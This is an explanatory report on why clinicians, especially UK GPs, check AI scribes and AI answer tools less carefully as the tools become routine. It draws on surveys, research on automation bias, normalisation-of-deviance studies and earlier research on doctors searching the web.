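# How clinicians' checking of AI tools fades as the tools become routine

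## The checks expected of clinicians and how a tool becomes routine

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists now use artificial intelligence (AI) software for some of their work, such as writing up consultations, answering medical questions and estimating patients' risk of disease. The software makes mistakes, so health services generally keep a clinician in the loop, meaning that a qualified person must review the output before it affects a patient. That person then signs off on (formally approves) the note, message or order and is responsible for it. This protects patients only to the extent that the clinician actually reviews the output, and a tool that was widely distrusted one year may be routine the next.

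General practitioners (GPs), the family doctors of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), moved from paper notes to electronic records in the 1990s and have since worked with software warnings, templates and risk scores. Their experience with those older tools is some of the best evidence on what may happen to checking as AI becomes routine.

### The tools in a GP's working day

A GP sees patients in short, back-to-back appointments and fits test results, repeat prescriptions and hospital letters around them, so any time spent checking a tool has to come out of the same working day. *Barriers and facilitators to the adoption of electronic clinical decision support systems* (Ford, Edelman and colleagues, 2021) puts the time available for a consultation at nine minutes. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of GPs in which 92 of the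 141 who used AI to write their notes were seeing 26 or more patients a day. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, reported in *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026) that 60% of GPs said they found it difficult at least once a week to provide the care they would like.

Most of the older tools are built into the patient's electronic record. As the GP writes a prescription, the prescribing software checks it against the record and warns the GP if the patient has a known allergy or already takes a drug that interacts with the new one. Risk calculators use the same data. QRISK, for example, estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. Both kinds of tool are decision support, which means software that gives advice, warnings or risk scores about a particular patient. For a general question, the GP leaves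 the record and searches the web or opens a drug database, which lists doses, side effects and interactions.

The newer tools run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note for the GP to correct and approve. Heidi Health and Accurx Scribe are common in Britain. Similar software drafts referral letters and replies to patients' messages. An AI answer tool takes a clinical question in ordinary words and returns prose, often with references. Some GPs use a general chatbot for this, and there are medical products such as OpenEvidence.

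*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes how these answers differ from a traditional risk score. Asking the same question twice may produce two different answers. The clinician's wording affects the answer, which sounds confident whether or not that confidence is justified. The exchange is also private, whereas a doctor in doubt might once have asked a colleague, who could have reacted with skepticism.

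These categories overlap. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, asked GPs what they used their scribes for, and 20 of the 216 current users who answered mentioned clinical decisions, such as working out possible diagnoses, which go beyond the products' intended use.

### How many doctors use them

In January 2026, 52% of 1,004 UK GPs reported using generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) in clinical practice, up from 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025 in earlier rounds of the same survey (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*). The respondents come from an online doctors' network and are probably keener on digital tools than GPs in general. But the team recruited all three rounds in the same way, so a change in who answers is unlikely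 to explain a doubling within a year.

The largest sample is in *How are GPs using AI?*, which the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, produced with the Royal College of General Practitioners in 2025. Of the 2,108 GPs surveyed, 28% used some AI tool. Across the whole sample, 13% used tools supplied by their practice, 11% used tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Kind of use | Share of all respondents | Source |
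|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1,004 UK GPs | Any generative AI | 52% | Blease and colleagues |
| January 2026 | the same GPs | Writing letters | 27% | Blease and colleagues |
| January 2026 | the same GPs | Notes produced during the consultation | 21% | Blease and colleagues |
| January 2026 | the same GPs | Suggesting possible diagnoses | 14% | Blease and colleagues |
| September–October 2025 | 598 UK GPs | AI scribe | 40% | Derksen and colleagues |
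| August 2025 | 1,003 UK GPs | AI scribe | 14% | Blease and colleagues |
| 2025 | 2,108 UK GPs | Any AI tool | 28% | Nuffield Trust |

The two scribe surveys ran within weeks of each other but produced very different figures. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company and got a young, male-leaning group, a third of whom trained other GPs. Trainers and men in their data were more likely to have used a scribe, but weighting the answers by sex and role raised the figure to 43%. The 14% comes from the doctors' network, where the later survey points to about 21% by January 2026. A fair guess is that between a fifth and two-fifths of GPs had used a scribe by the start of 2026, and the share has probably risen since.

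There are fewer figures for AI answer tools. Among the GPs who used generative AI in January 2026, 28% used it for possible diagnoses and 27% for treatment options. Of these users, 47% of locums, who fill in at practices for short periods, asked about diagnoses, compared with 21% of practice partners. Use may be more common among hospital doctors. In the Royal College of Physicians' *The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI*, 69% of 305 physicians said they put clinical questions to AI tools through personal access.

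Comparable counts for primary care outside the UK are hard to find. Blease and colleagues describe European research as lacking. For the United States, Hunton and colleagues cite a national survey in which physicians' use of language models to summarise research and standards of care rose by 33% in two years, but the survey covers all specialties.

None of this measures how routine a tool has become, since a GP who tried ChatGPT on one letter counts the same as one who uses it all day. Derksen and colleagues come closest to measuring it, reporting that current users of the scribe switched it on in 60% of consultations on average, with a range from 5% to 100%. The Royal College of Physicians' *Snapshot of UK physicians* found in June 2025 that 16% of 571 hospital physicians used AI every day and 30% never did.

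### Oversight norms and checking habits

An oversight norm is a shared professional expectation that clinicians will check a tool's output in a certain way. A checking habit is the checking they actually do. The following consultation, which is invented but ordinary, shows how a habit can come to differ from the norm without anyone noticing.

A 62-year-old man sees his GP about a swollen, painful big toe that looks like gout. His kidneys work poorly, so she asks an AI answer tool what dose of colchicine, a gout drug, would be safe. The tool gives a dose and three references. She knows she should open a reference or look the dose up in the drug database, and check the date of the kidney result she typed in. But the dose is roughly what she remembers, the tool has been right every time so far, and the next patient is waiting, so she prescribes it without checking. She closes a drug interaction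 warning because she has seen it often. The AI scribe has drafted a note recording that the patient took ibuprofen this week, although he said he did not. (Derksen and colleagues mention that clinicians have reported this error, "did" for "did not".) She skims the note and signs it.

The patient recovers. If a researcher asked the GP that evening whether doctors should check an AI tool's output, she would sincerely say yes.

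For that reason, surveys of doctors' beliefs about oversight are weak evidence about checking. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported a survey in which only 1% of doctors said they would follow an AI system's judgement if they disagreed with it. The question covers only cases where a doctor has reached a view and noticed that the AI's differs, so it leaves out cases like that of the GP with the gout patient, who never disagreed with the tool.

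Clinicians sometimes disagree about which checks are expected. Of the 141 scribe users in the August 2025 survey, 63% routinely asked patients for consent. One who did not said the scribe was "just a scribing tool" and no different from a Dictaphone, which she had used for referral letters without asking permission. Her checking had not lapsed, because she was following the expectations that went with the older machine, and those did not include asking. Another GP relied on notices on the doors and desks.

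The same gap appears when GPs choose a tool. One of the 11 GPs whom Ford and colleagues interviewed said that medical school had taught doctors to be "sceptical until we've got the evidence", but also described practices picking up alerts from one another by word of mouth. Four years later, 63% of current scribe users in Derksen's study had chosen their product on a colleague's recommendation, while 26% said their practice had commissioned it. A GP can learn from a colleague that a tool fits the working day, but a colleague's recommendation is a poor guide to how often the tool is wrong.

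### Six checks

"Checking the AI" covers several separate activities, and a clinician may keep up one while dropping another.

1. Asking where information comes from. Who made the tool, what research supports it, and which source does this particular answer rest on?
2. Checking what went in. A risk score is only as good as the blood pressure and smoking status in the record. With an answer tool, the input is the clinician's own question, including whatever she left out of it.
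3. Comparing the output with the evidence. For a drug dose this means opening the reference or the drug database. For a scribe's note the evidence is what people said in the room, and the GP's memory of it fades by the hour.
4. Forming one's own view, preferably before reading the machine's. Hunton and colleagues point to an awkward feature of this check: clinicians tend to consult AI on complex or ill-defined problems, where their own judgement is least secure.
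5. Telling the patient, and recording that a tool played a part.
6. Vetting the tool before anyone uses it, and reporting its faults afterwards. This is mostly a job for the practice, but a GP who brings in her own chatbot has taken it on herself, whether or not she realises it.

Derksen and colleagues report that professional bodies advise GPs to use an AI scribe only if it is registered as a medical device and has been assessed for clinical safety and data protection. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has reminded GPs that the individual user or the practice is liable.

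Researchers can observe some of these checks more easily than others. A correction to a note leaves an entry in the record, and consent can too, but reading a note carefully and finding nothing wrong leaves no trace. In the August 2025 survey, 41% of scribe users said they corrected nearly all their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The 16% may read carelessly, or they may have simpler consultations and better drafts.

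### How a tool becomes routine

Normalisation is the process by which a new tool becomes such an ordinary part of work that people stop remarking on it. Health researchers often study it with normalisation process theory, which Carl May and Tracy Finch of Newcastle University set out in 2009 (*Implementing, Embedding, and Integrating Practices*). May and colleagues had built an earlier model by re-analysing healthcare studies, but it dealt only with what people do together to make an innovation routine. According to *Understanding implementation context and social processes through integrating Normalization Process Theory*, the full theory added three mechanisms. The theory's central idea is that practices become routine, and stay routine, because people keep working at them.

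That work is of four kinds, which *What helped and hindered implementation of an intervention package to reduce smoking* briefly defines. Coherence is working out what the new thing is and why anyone would adopt it. The GP with the Dictaphone had done this for herself, but GPs as a group have not reached agreement. In January 2026, 46% saw generative AI as a helpful collaborator, 21% saw it as a simple tool like a stethoscope, and 23% were unsure. Cognitive participation is committing to the tool and persuading others to do the same, which for scribes has largely happened through those recommendations between colleagues. Collective action is the practical work of using the tool, which means switching it on, telling the patient and editing the draft.

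The fourth kind, reflexive monitoring, is the most relevant to checking. It is users' appraisal of a practice once they are using it. According to a stroke-care protocol, *A person-centred care transition support for people with stroke/TIA*, it involves "evaluating the effects, determining the value of the intervention" and modifying it. Users may reject a practice after appraising it. Derksen and colleagues found that 136 of their 598 GPs had used a scribe and stopped, most often because the practice did not support it (32%) or because of medicolegal and liability issues (28%). Only 10% of those who stopped cited a lack of benefit, and two-thirds meant to use one again.

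This appraisal is different from checking each note. A GP who decides after a month that her scribe is good has judged the tool as a whole. She may well be right, since 55% of users in the August 2025 survey rated the drafts better than standard notes. But that judgement gives her a reason to read later notes less closely, and she can then base her appraisal only on the errors she still catches. Checking also uses up the time savings that made the tool attractive, so a doctor who spends too long on it can stop using the tool or check less. In interviews for the General Medical Council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, some doctors questioned whether AI saved time, because they distrusted certain diagnostic and decision support systems and spent longer checking the results.

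May and Finch's theory does not predict which she will choose. Psychologists have their own accounts of why a person follows a machine over other evidence (automation bias) or stops watching one that is usually right (automation complacency). The sociological theory adds that checking is itself a practice, and needs the same work as any other to become routine. *Understanding factors influencing uptake and sustainable use of the PINCER intervention* applies the theory to a safeguard, a scheme for making prescribing safer in English general practice. AI scribes have mostly spread without similar work to make checking routine. A GP who no longer reads every note can still recommend a scribe to a colleague, but she cannot pass on the habit of checking.

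## Why people stop checking a tool that is usually right

The first explanations came from aviation. Autopilots and warning systems took over much of the work of flying and left pilots to supervise, and psychologists wanted to know why trained people supervised badly. Their theories, which concern one person and one machine, explain fairly well how a GP starts to skim notes she used to read. Sociologists who study accidents explain better how a whole practice comes to regard skimming as normal.

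### Complacency and bias

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, and disuse is neglecting one that could help. Alert fatigue, in which doctors get so many trivial warnings that they stop reading them, is an example of disuse. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without considering the people who must supervise it.

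Vaishya and Vaish (2026) explain in an editorial for surgeons, *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, that misuse leads to errors of commission and omission. A clinician makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by failing to act because the tool gave no warning. If the colchicine dose in the gout consultation had been too high for a man with poor kidney function, prescribing it would have been an error of commission. If the prescribing software had given no warning because one of his other drugs was missing from the record, and the GP had therefore assumed the prescription was safe, that would have been an error of omission.

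Omissions are probably harder to catch than wrong entries. A GP can see a wrong dose on the screen, but she will miss a symptom that the AI scribe left out unless she remembers the patient mentioning it. Reassurance from a machine also seems especially persuasive. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

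Complacency and bias can leave the same error in a note in different ways. A complacent GP doesn't read the note, while a biased one reads that the patient took ibuprofen, half remembers him saying he didn't, and leaves the sentence in because she assumes the software heard him better than she did. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, noted that researchers had usually treated the two separately, and proposed a single explanation based on attention. In the experiments they reviewed, complacency appeared when people had to do manual tasks that competed with the automated one for their attention. People attend to the automated task last because it seems to need them least.

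In a common experiment, volunteers handle several tasks in a flight simulator, one of them automated, and researchers test whether they notice when the automation fails. Volunteers tend to miss more failures if the automation has been steadily reliable than if its reliability has varied. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this and several related findings in a computer model based on networks of simple linked units. The word "complacency" should be used with care because it suggests laziness or smugness, and the model produces the same effect without either.

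According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people in clinical work are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks on hand and their shift is ending. All three conditions can apply to a GP finishing her notes at half past six. Tiredness and boredom may matter less than they seem to, though. *Vigilance impossible*, a study of airline pilots at work, found that their monitoring did not get worse over time, unlike that of volunteers in laboratories. The pilots missed things after interruptions. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered, mostly at moments when it would do little harm.

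### Workload and time pressure

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies and found that wrong advice from decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by a relative 26%. If clinicians got 10 cases in 100 wrong unaided, they would get between 12 and 13 wrong with wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues listed workload and time pressure among the factors that might make the bias worse.

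Automation bias can occur without multitasking, so the evidence on workload is less clear-cut than the simulator experiments suggest. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found the bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis, where checking the machine's answer was complicated. A GP with a quiet afternoon may still accept an answer because confirming it would mean reading three papers. Lyell and Coiera also warned that few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

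Studies conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. The usual theory is that it does, because a deadline adds to mental load. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. In the paper's own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The experts abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not raise that rate, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts moved further towards the AI's figure.

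The studies may therefore conflict partly because they measure different things. A study that recorded only whether an answer flipped from right to wrong would have found no effect of time pressure on these pathologists. The task may matter too. A hurried person might skip a tool that takes effort to consult and decide alone, but an AI scribe's draft is already on the screen, and accepting it is the quickest thing to do. If this guess is right, hurry is more dangerous with AI scribes than the mixed findings suggest.

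Experience gives some protection. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice still influenced experienced radiologists, but less than it influenced their less experienced colleagues.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, notes that health services often introduce AI to lighten clinicians' mental load, but that clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing the output less carefully.

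### When a check is worth its cost

Every check takes time and most checks find nothing. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the check catches, L the harm avoided by catching one, and c the cost of the check. The check pays when

p × d × L > c

We can compare the harm of errors with the effort of checking by measuring both in minutes of a GP's time. Suppose that 4% of her AI scribe's notes contain an error, that reading a note properly takes one minute, and that she catches half the errors that way. On average, she then catches one error for every 50 notes she reads, so reading them is worthwhile if catching an average error is worth more than 50 minutes of her time. Catching a wrong dose of colchicine, which can kill in overdose, is worth far more than that, though catching a misspelt street name is worth less.

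If the supplier improves the software until only 1% of notes are wrong, the threshold rises to 200 minutes, so each check becomes harder to justify.

The GP can also skim. Suppose a skim takes 15 seconds and catches a quarter of the errors. It is worthwhile if catching an average error is worth more than 25 minutes of the GP's time. Reading properly takes another 45 seconds and catches another quarter, but the extra time is worthwhile only if catching an average error is worth more than 75 minutes. At 60 minutes, a full reading is better than no reading, but a skim is better than either. These numbers are invented, but in general a check can be worth the time it takes and still be a worse choice than a quicker check that catches fewer errors.

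The formula ignores the fact that the GP spends the minute checking while the patient bears most of the harm. A GP who counts only her own time and her own risk of a complaint will check too little, even if she calculates correctly. The formula also treats every output alike, whereas a sensible GP would use a different p for a consultation in a noisy room and a different L for a line about drugs. She also usually estimates p and d from her own experience of the tool, which can mislead her.

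### Missed errors make a tool look better

A clinician sees only the errors she catches, so the error rate she observes is the tool's actual error rate multiplied by the share of errors she catches. If 4% of notes are wrong and she catches half the errors, she observes a rate of 2%. If her attention falls and she catches only a quarter, she observes 1%, and the tool appears to have improved.

| Situation | Flawed notes per 1,000 | Errors she catches | Errors she misses | Error rate she sees |
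|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% wrong, half caught | 40 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| 4% wrong, a quarter caught | 40 | 10 | 30 | 1% |
| 2% wrong, half caught | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1% |

A GP who has become less attentive and a GP whose software has improved both notice errors 1% of the time, but the less attentive GP misses three times as many.

This reassurance then affects how much a GP checks next. If she believes the error rate is 1%, she would conclude that a full reading is worthwhile only when catching an average error is worth at least 200 minutes of her time. At the real rate of 4%, the threshold is 50 minutes. So she reads less, catches fewer errors and thinks better of the tool. To correct that impression, she has to hear about missed errors from someone else, such as a patient who reads his own record or a pharmacist who phones about a dose, and many errors in notes are never reported back to her.

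### What a hundred good notes prove

A run of correct outputs is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n outputs without an error. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

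After 100 faultless notes, the true rate of flawed notes may still be about 3%. For a GP who sees 30 patients a day on 220 days a year, that would mean about 200 flawed notes in 6,600 consultations.

Even that assumes she would have noticed any error in the first 100 notes. If she catches only half of errors, the true error rate could still be about 6%, or nearly 400 flawed notes a year. If 4% of notes are wrong, a GP who catches every error has less than a 2% chance of finding none in 100 notes, while one who catches a quarter of them has a 37% chance. To show that fewer than one note in a thousand is wrong, she would need to check about 3,000 notes thoroughly and find no errors. That is 100 working days' worth of notes, and she might have to start again after a software update.

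People can become confident after a single success. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, describes a near miss on the railway outside Doncaster in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their site without incident while trains were still running. From that one walk, they assumed they could do the same after lunch, when the near miss happened. They all agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part.

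### How one person's shortcut becomes the group's practice

The track workers made that mistake together. The best-known account of how groups do this comes from the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, which had eroded on earlier flights. *Out of this world*, which retells the story for surgeons, says engineers knew about the erosion but accepted it because nothing bad had followed at once. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. ASHRM's *Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare* (2021) quotes her description of people "so much accustomed to a deviation that they don't consider it as deviant".

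Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, applied the idea to hospitals. One of his cases came from a neonatal nurse. Newborns need tiny doses, so nurses often had some of a drug left over. To prevent theft, the unit required a second nurse to watch the first discard it and then enter her own password in the drug cabinet's computer as proof. The nurses were busy, disliked interrupting one another and resented the suggestion that they might steal, so they shared their passwords, and each entered her colleague's as well as her own. The computer still recorded two nurses for every disposal, although the second was somewhere else. A GP's approval on an AI-drafted note can similarly become a record of a check that didn't happen.

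Banja describes how newcomers pick up such a habit. They see a deviation, often by someone senior, and are told that this is how things are done. Rewards and penalties then push them to conform, and they find reasons why the shortcut is acceptable or even necessary. A doctor told him about an operation they watched as a medical student, in which the surgeon twice touched an instrument to his face mask and kept using it. When the student asked about this, a nurse said it was no big deal because they would load the patient with antibiotics. The patient recovered, so the student saw the shortcut work.

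Even a newcomer who notices something odd can get used to it. One clinician interviewed for the hospital study *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* arrived to find the rules for obtaining blood for transfusion looser than anywhere he had worked, but after a while he just accepted them. General practice may be exposed to this because, in Derksen and colleagues' survey, GPs who train others were more likely than their colleagues to have used a scribe. A trainee who never sees her trainer open a reference is unlikely to realise that he has skipped a step.

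It is harder to observe how carefully a GP reads than how a surgeon operates. Others in the practice can see that a partner went home at six, but not whether she read her notes or skimmed them. Colleagues probably pick up from each other an idea of how long the paperwork should take, and a GP who still reads every line then looks slow.

In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook traced the disaster to what he called practical drift, in which each unit had adapted the written procedures to its own daily work. The adaptations made sense locally, but they were dangerous because each unit believed the others were still following the rules as written. Oversight of an AI scribe can weaken in the same way. The supplier relies on the GP to read each draft, the GP relies on her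 practice to have vetted the product, and the practice may rely on the supplier's paperwork.

The French safety researcher René Amalberti puts more weight on pressure. In his account, which *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* summarises, people in every safety-critical workplace depart a little from written procedure, and their managers often see this as efficient. When time or staff run short, the departures become more frequent and turn into accepted workarounds. At first staff know they are taking a risk, and they may go back to good practice if the pressure lifts. If it doesn't, the workarounds become entrenched and staff move further and further from the rule.

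If GPs skim an AI tool's output because they are short of time, as Amalberti's account suggests, longer appointments should lead them to read more of it, provided the habit is recent. But longer appointments would give them no reason to change if they skim because nothing has ever gone wrong, which is closer to Vaughan's explanation.

This literature is limited as evidence because its most famous cases are disasters, and investigators worked backwards from them. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* remarks that early warning signals always seem to turn up after a major accident, but similar signals must also turn up in many organisations that never have one, and nobody investigates those. Banja's examples are mostly anecdotes, though in a separate newsletter article from August 2010 he cites a study in which about 17% of anaesthesiologists disconnected blood pressure or heart monitoring before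 the patient had woken and come off the breathing tube. The study shows that this shortcut was common, but not that it became more common over time, which is what normalisation means.

The idea also applies only where there is a rule to deviate from. Banja defines deviation as breaking an operational rule, or departing from one enough to raise the risk to patients unreasonably. Some of the rules for AI scribes and answer tools are unsettled, and the GP who thought of her scribe as a Dictaphone didn't think she was breaking any.

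### The case for checking less

Some researchers think that much of what others call complacency is good judgement. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators supervise machines, was the concept's best-known critic. In 2000, he and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by Aerossurance).

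Attention is limited, so even someone who divides it perfectly between several tasks will be looking elsewhere when some of the failures occur. A missed failure is therefore not enough to show that the person was complacent. An investigator first has to show how often the person should have looked.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply that step for the flight simulator. It assigns a penalty to each strategy for dividing attention between the tasks, finds the best strategy, and compares volunteers' behaviour with it. Volunteers whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others, so their behaviour was not optimal. But they became more efficient as the experiment went on, whereas people who were growing complacent should have become less so. This result supports Moray's side. However,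 the best strategy in the model was the same regardless of the automation's reliability, so the model does not support the idea that people should look less often at a reliable machine.

As a tool's errors become rarer, each check becomes less valuable, and at some point checking is a waste of time. A GP who spends a minute checking each of thirty notes a day uses half an hour, about the time of three appointments, and the patients who would have had those appointments are worse off. GPs already act on a laboratory's potassium measurement without repeating it, and nobody thinks them negligent. By the same reasoning, a GP who still reads every word of an AI scribe's notes after a year of good drafts may be making a mistake.

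This is right, but it depends on having a reliable estimate of p. Laboratories regularly run samples with known values through their machines, so the GP can rely on a measured p. With a scribe or an answer tool, she often relies on her own impression of p, which will be too low if she has missed errors.

Her impression also comes mostly from ordinary patients. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system may give wrong answers just as confidently when a case is unlike those it learned from. L also changes. A lecture published by NASA makes the general point that greater automation helps more when it works but causes bigger problems when it fails, because the people supervising it have lost track of the situation. So a low error rate can justify lighter checking, but only if someone other than the user has measured it on patients like hers.

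### Telling adjustment from complacency

Both accounts predict that clinicians will check a tool less as it becomes familiar, so a decline in checking is not by itself evidence for one over the other. Neither is a missed error, since a GP who sensibly reads one note in five will miss mistakes in the other four. Less checking on busy days also fits both accounts, because the time a check takes is then harder to spare.

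The most direct test is to measure p, the error rate of the drafts, separately from the GP's corrections. Someone other than the GP compares a sample of her signed notes with recordings of the consultations, counts the errors she corrected and the errors she left, and repeats the count some months later. If she corrects half as many notes as before and the drafts contain half as many errors, she has lost nothing by relaxing. If she corrects fewer notes but the drafts contain as many errors as before, her attention has slipped. The audit can also be compared with her own estimate of how often the scribe is wrong, which should be roughly right if she has adjusted sensibly but will be too low if she is caught in the feedback loop.

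Which parts a clinician stops checking can help show whether she is weighing the effort of checking against the risk of harm or has become complacent. If she is weighing them, she would keep reading the lines about drugs, doses and allergies long after she had stopped reading the small talk, and would read more closely when the supplier changed the software or a patient spoke through an interpreter. If she is complacent, her attention to the dangerous lines should fall about as fast as her attention to the harmless ones.

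Researchers can test this and measure d directly by planting errors of known seriousness in the drafts during simulated consultations. Moray's description fits if clinicians catch nine in ten of the planted dose errors and three in ten of the trivial ones, but not if they catch three in ten of both.

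## Looking up answers, from search engines to AI answer tools

By the mid-2000s doctors were typing symptoms into Google, and some of their colleagues were alarmed. Much of the debate that followed was about whether busy doctors would notice where a web page came from, and whether they should tell patients they had looked something up. AI answer tools raise both questions again. Web search is the closest precedent for these tools, although researchers collected limited data on how doctors used it.

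### Googling for a diagnosis

Hangwi Tang, a hospital doctor in Brisbane, was telling a family that nobody could be certain why a 16-year-old water polo player had a clot in a vein below the collarbone. The patient's father interrupted with the diagnosis, Paget-von Schrötter syndrome, which he had found by googling the symptoms.

Tang and Ng (2006), in *Googling for a diagnosis*, then tested how well Google worked for doctors. They took 26 diagnostic cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published in 2005, chose three to five search terms from each, and searched before reading the answer. They picked up to three diagnoses that seemed to fit from the first few pages of results. One of these was correct in 15 cases (58%).

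With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 38% and 77%. The result also depended on who was searching. Tang and Ng picked phrases that rarely occur together, such as "cardiac arrest sleep", and then had to decide which of the diseases on the screen suited the patient. One was training in respiratory and sleep medicine and the other was a rheumatologist. They acknowledged that they sometimes recognised the disease themselves, which could have affected the terms they chose. They expected Google to do worse with vague symptoms and with unusual presentations of common diseases, which describes many problems in general practice.

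In a BMJ editorial printed with the study, Martin Gardner of the University of Glasgow objected that Google had not diagnosed anything, according to a summary in Internal Medicine World Report's *Need a Diagnosis?* (2007). He argued that Google had ranked documents and that doctors had used their expertise to choose the search terms.

Two weeks later, a letter by Taubert (2006), *Use of Google as a diagnostic aid*, advised doctors to add the name of a source they trusted to the search. Doctors who do this judge the source before they see any answer. When Taubert looked up pigmented lesions inside the cheek, Google returned 55,000 results. Adding "emedicine", the name of an online clinical reference, cut them to 106, and the first was a full review of a syndrome that causes such lesions.

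People disagreed about whether doctors could judge sources. Tang thought they could. KevinMD's *The authors of that now-famous BMJ study worry about the fire* (2006) reported his complaint that some readers had taken the paper to recommend Google as a main diagnostic tool, and quoted him as saying of the rubbish on the web that "an expert can weed that out quickly". Susan Andrews, a family physician in Tennessee, told Chin (2006), in *Doctors offer insights and caveats for Internet searches*, that after 30 years of training and experience she could scan a list of results and quickly spot the quacks. But *Interesting responses to BMJ article* (2006), a blog post about the comments on the BMJ's website, described a consultant who taught doctors to use the internet and had found that many could not tell good sources from poor ones. All three were speaking from experience and gave no measurements.

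### What GPs did once searching was ordinary

By 2015 searching online was routine. MacWalter, McKay and Bowie (2016), in *Utilisation of internet resources for continuing professional development*, surveyed 383 GPs in Scotland, of whom 71% used the internet for work every day and 93% used it to answer clinical questions. More of them listed Scottish national guidelines as a resource (79%) than Google (61%) or Wikipedia (30%). Only 11.5% of the GPs invited to the online survey replied, and those who did were probably more at ease online than the rest.

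These GPs evidently cared about sources, but a list of favourite websites is weak evidence of what a GP opens between patients. An earlier review had described the fourth most popular resource, a quick reference site called GP Notebook, as unclear about its peer review and its evidence.

For *The application of foraging theory to the information searching behaviour*, Dwairy, Dowell and Stahl (2011) asked GPs around Wellington, New Zealand, in 2005 to log their next search for clinical information from start to finish, leaving out quick look-ups such as drug doses. Seventy-one GPs did so. They consulted colleagues most often (38% of the sources they used), then books (22%). Search engines accounted for 11%. A whole search took 17.7 minutes on average, about twice the length of a British GP's consultation.

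GPs found an answer in a single source about 70% of the time, and 89% had one after searching up to three sources. Most of that gain came from GPs trying another source when one had failed to give an answer, which is not evidence of checking. Better evidence is that in 16 of the 64 cases (25%) where a GP found an answer in the first or second source, the GP went on to another source anyway. Dwairy and colleagues did not ask why, but thought the GPs were probably double-checking.

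That quarter is the closest available baseline for how often GPs checked an answer they had looked up. It is rough, because the GPs knew that researchers would read their logs, and they judged for themselves whether an answer was any good. Still, GPs accepted the first answer they found three times out of four, at a time when most of them were asking colleagues and opening books. A future study finding that doctors check one AI answer in four would therefore not show a decline from this baseline.

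Earlier research cited in *Clinical questions in primary care* (Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues, 2022) suggests that clinicians have about one question for every two patients and look up answers to fewer than half of these questions. They may not search if they expect it to take more than 90 seconds. Viegas Dias and colleagues collected 206 questions from doctors in two Lisbon practices and found answers to 93% of them in online evidence-based resources, in a median time of four minutes. Clinicians will therefore often use an AI answer tool that replies within seconds when they would otherwise have guessed or left the question unanswered, and only sometimes in place of a careful search.

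### Searches that made the answer worse

Looking things up generally helps. Maggio, Aakre and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Clinicians' Use of Electronic Knowledge Resources*, pooled studies of curated references such as UpToDate and found that clinicians who used them made better decisions and that patients benefited slightly, though many of the studies had potential conflicts of interest. But a doctor can also abandon a correct answer after a search.

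In *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013) asked 110 primary care physicians 14 yes-or-no questions. One was whether patients with asthma should double their inhaled steroid as a first step when symptoms flare up (they should not). Each physician then searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for four of the questions. They had usually answered two of these correctly and two incorrectly, but did not know which. Afterwards they answered all 14 again. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 50% to about 60%, but after 41 of the 440 searches (9%), physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one.

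Other studies had found similar rates. Westbrook and colleagues reported 7% in 2005, and McKibbon and Fridsma reported 11% in 2006 for clinicians who chose their own online resources.

The 9% understates the risk to a physician who starts out right. Only 222 of the searches began with a correct answer, and 18% of those ended with a wrong one. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since the physicians also changed 6% of their correct answers to questions they had not searched. Even so, physicians who started with a correct answer were about three times as likely to end up wrong if they searched.

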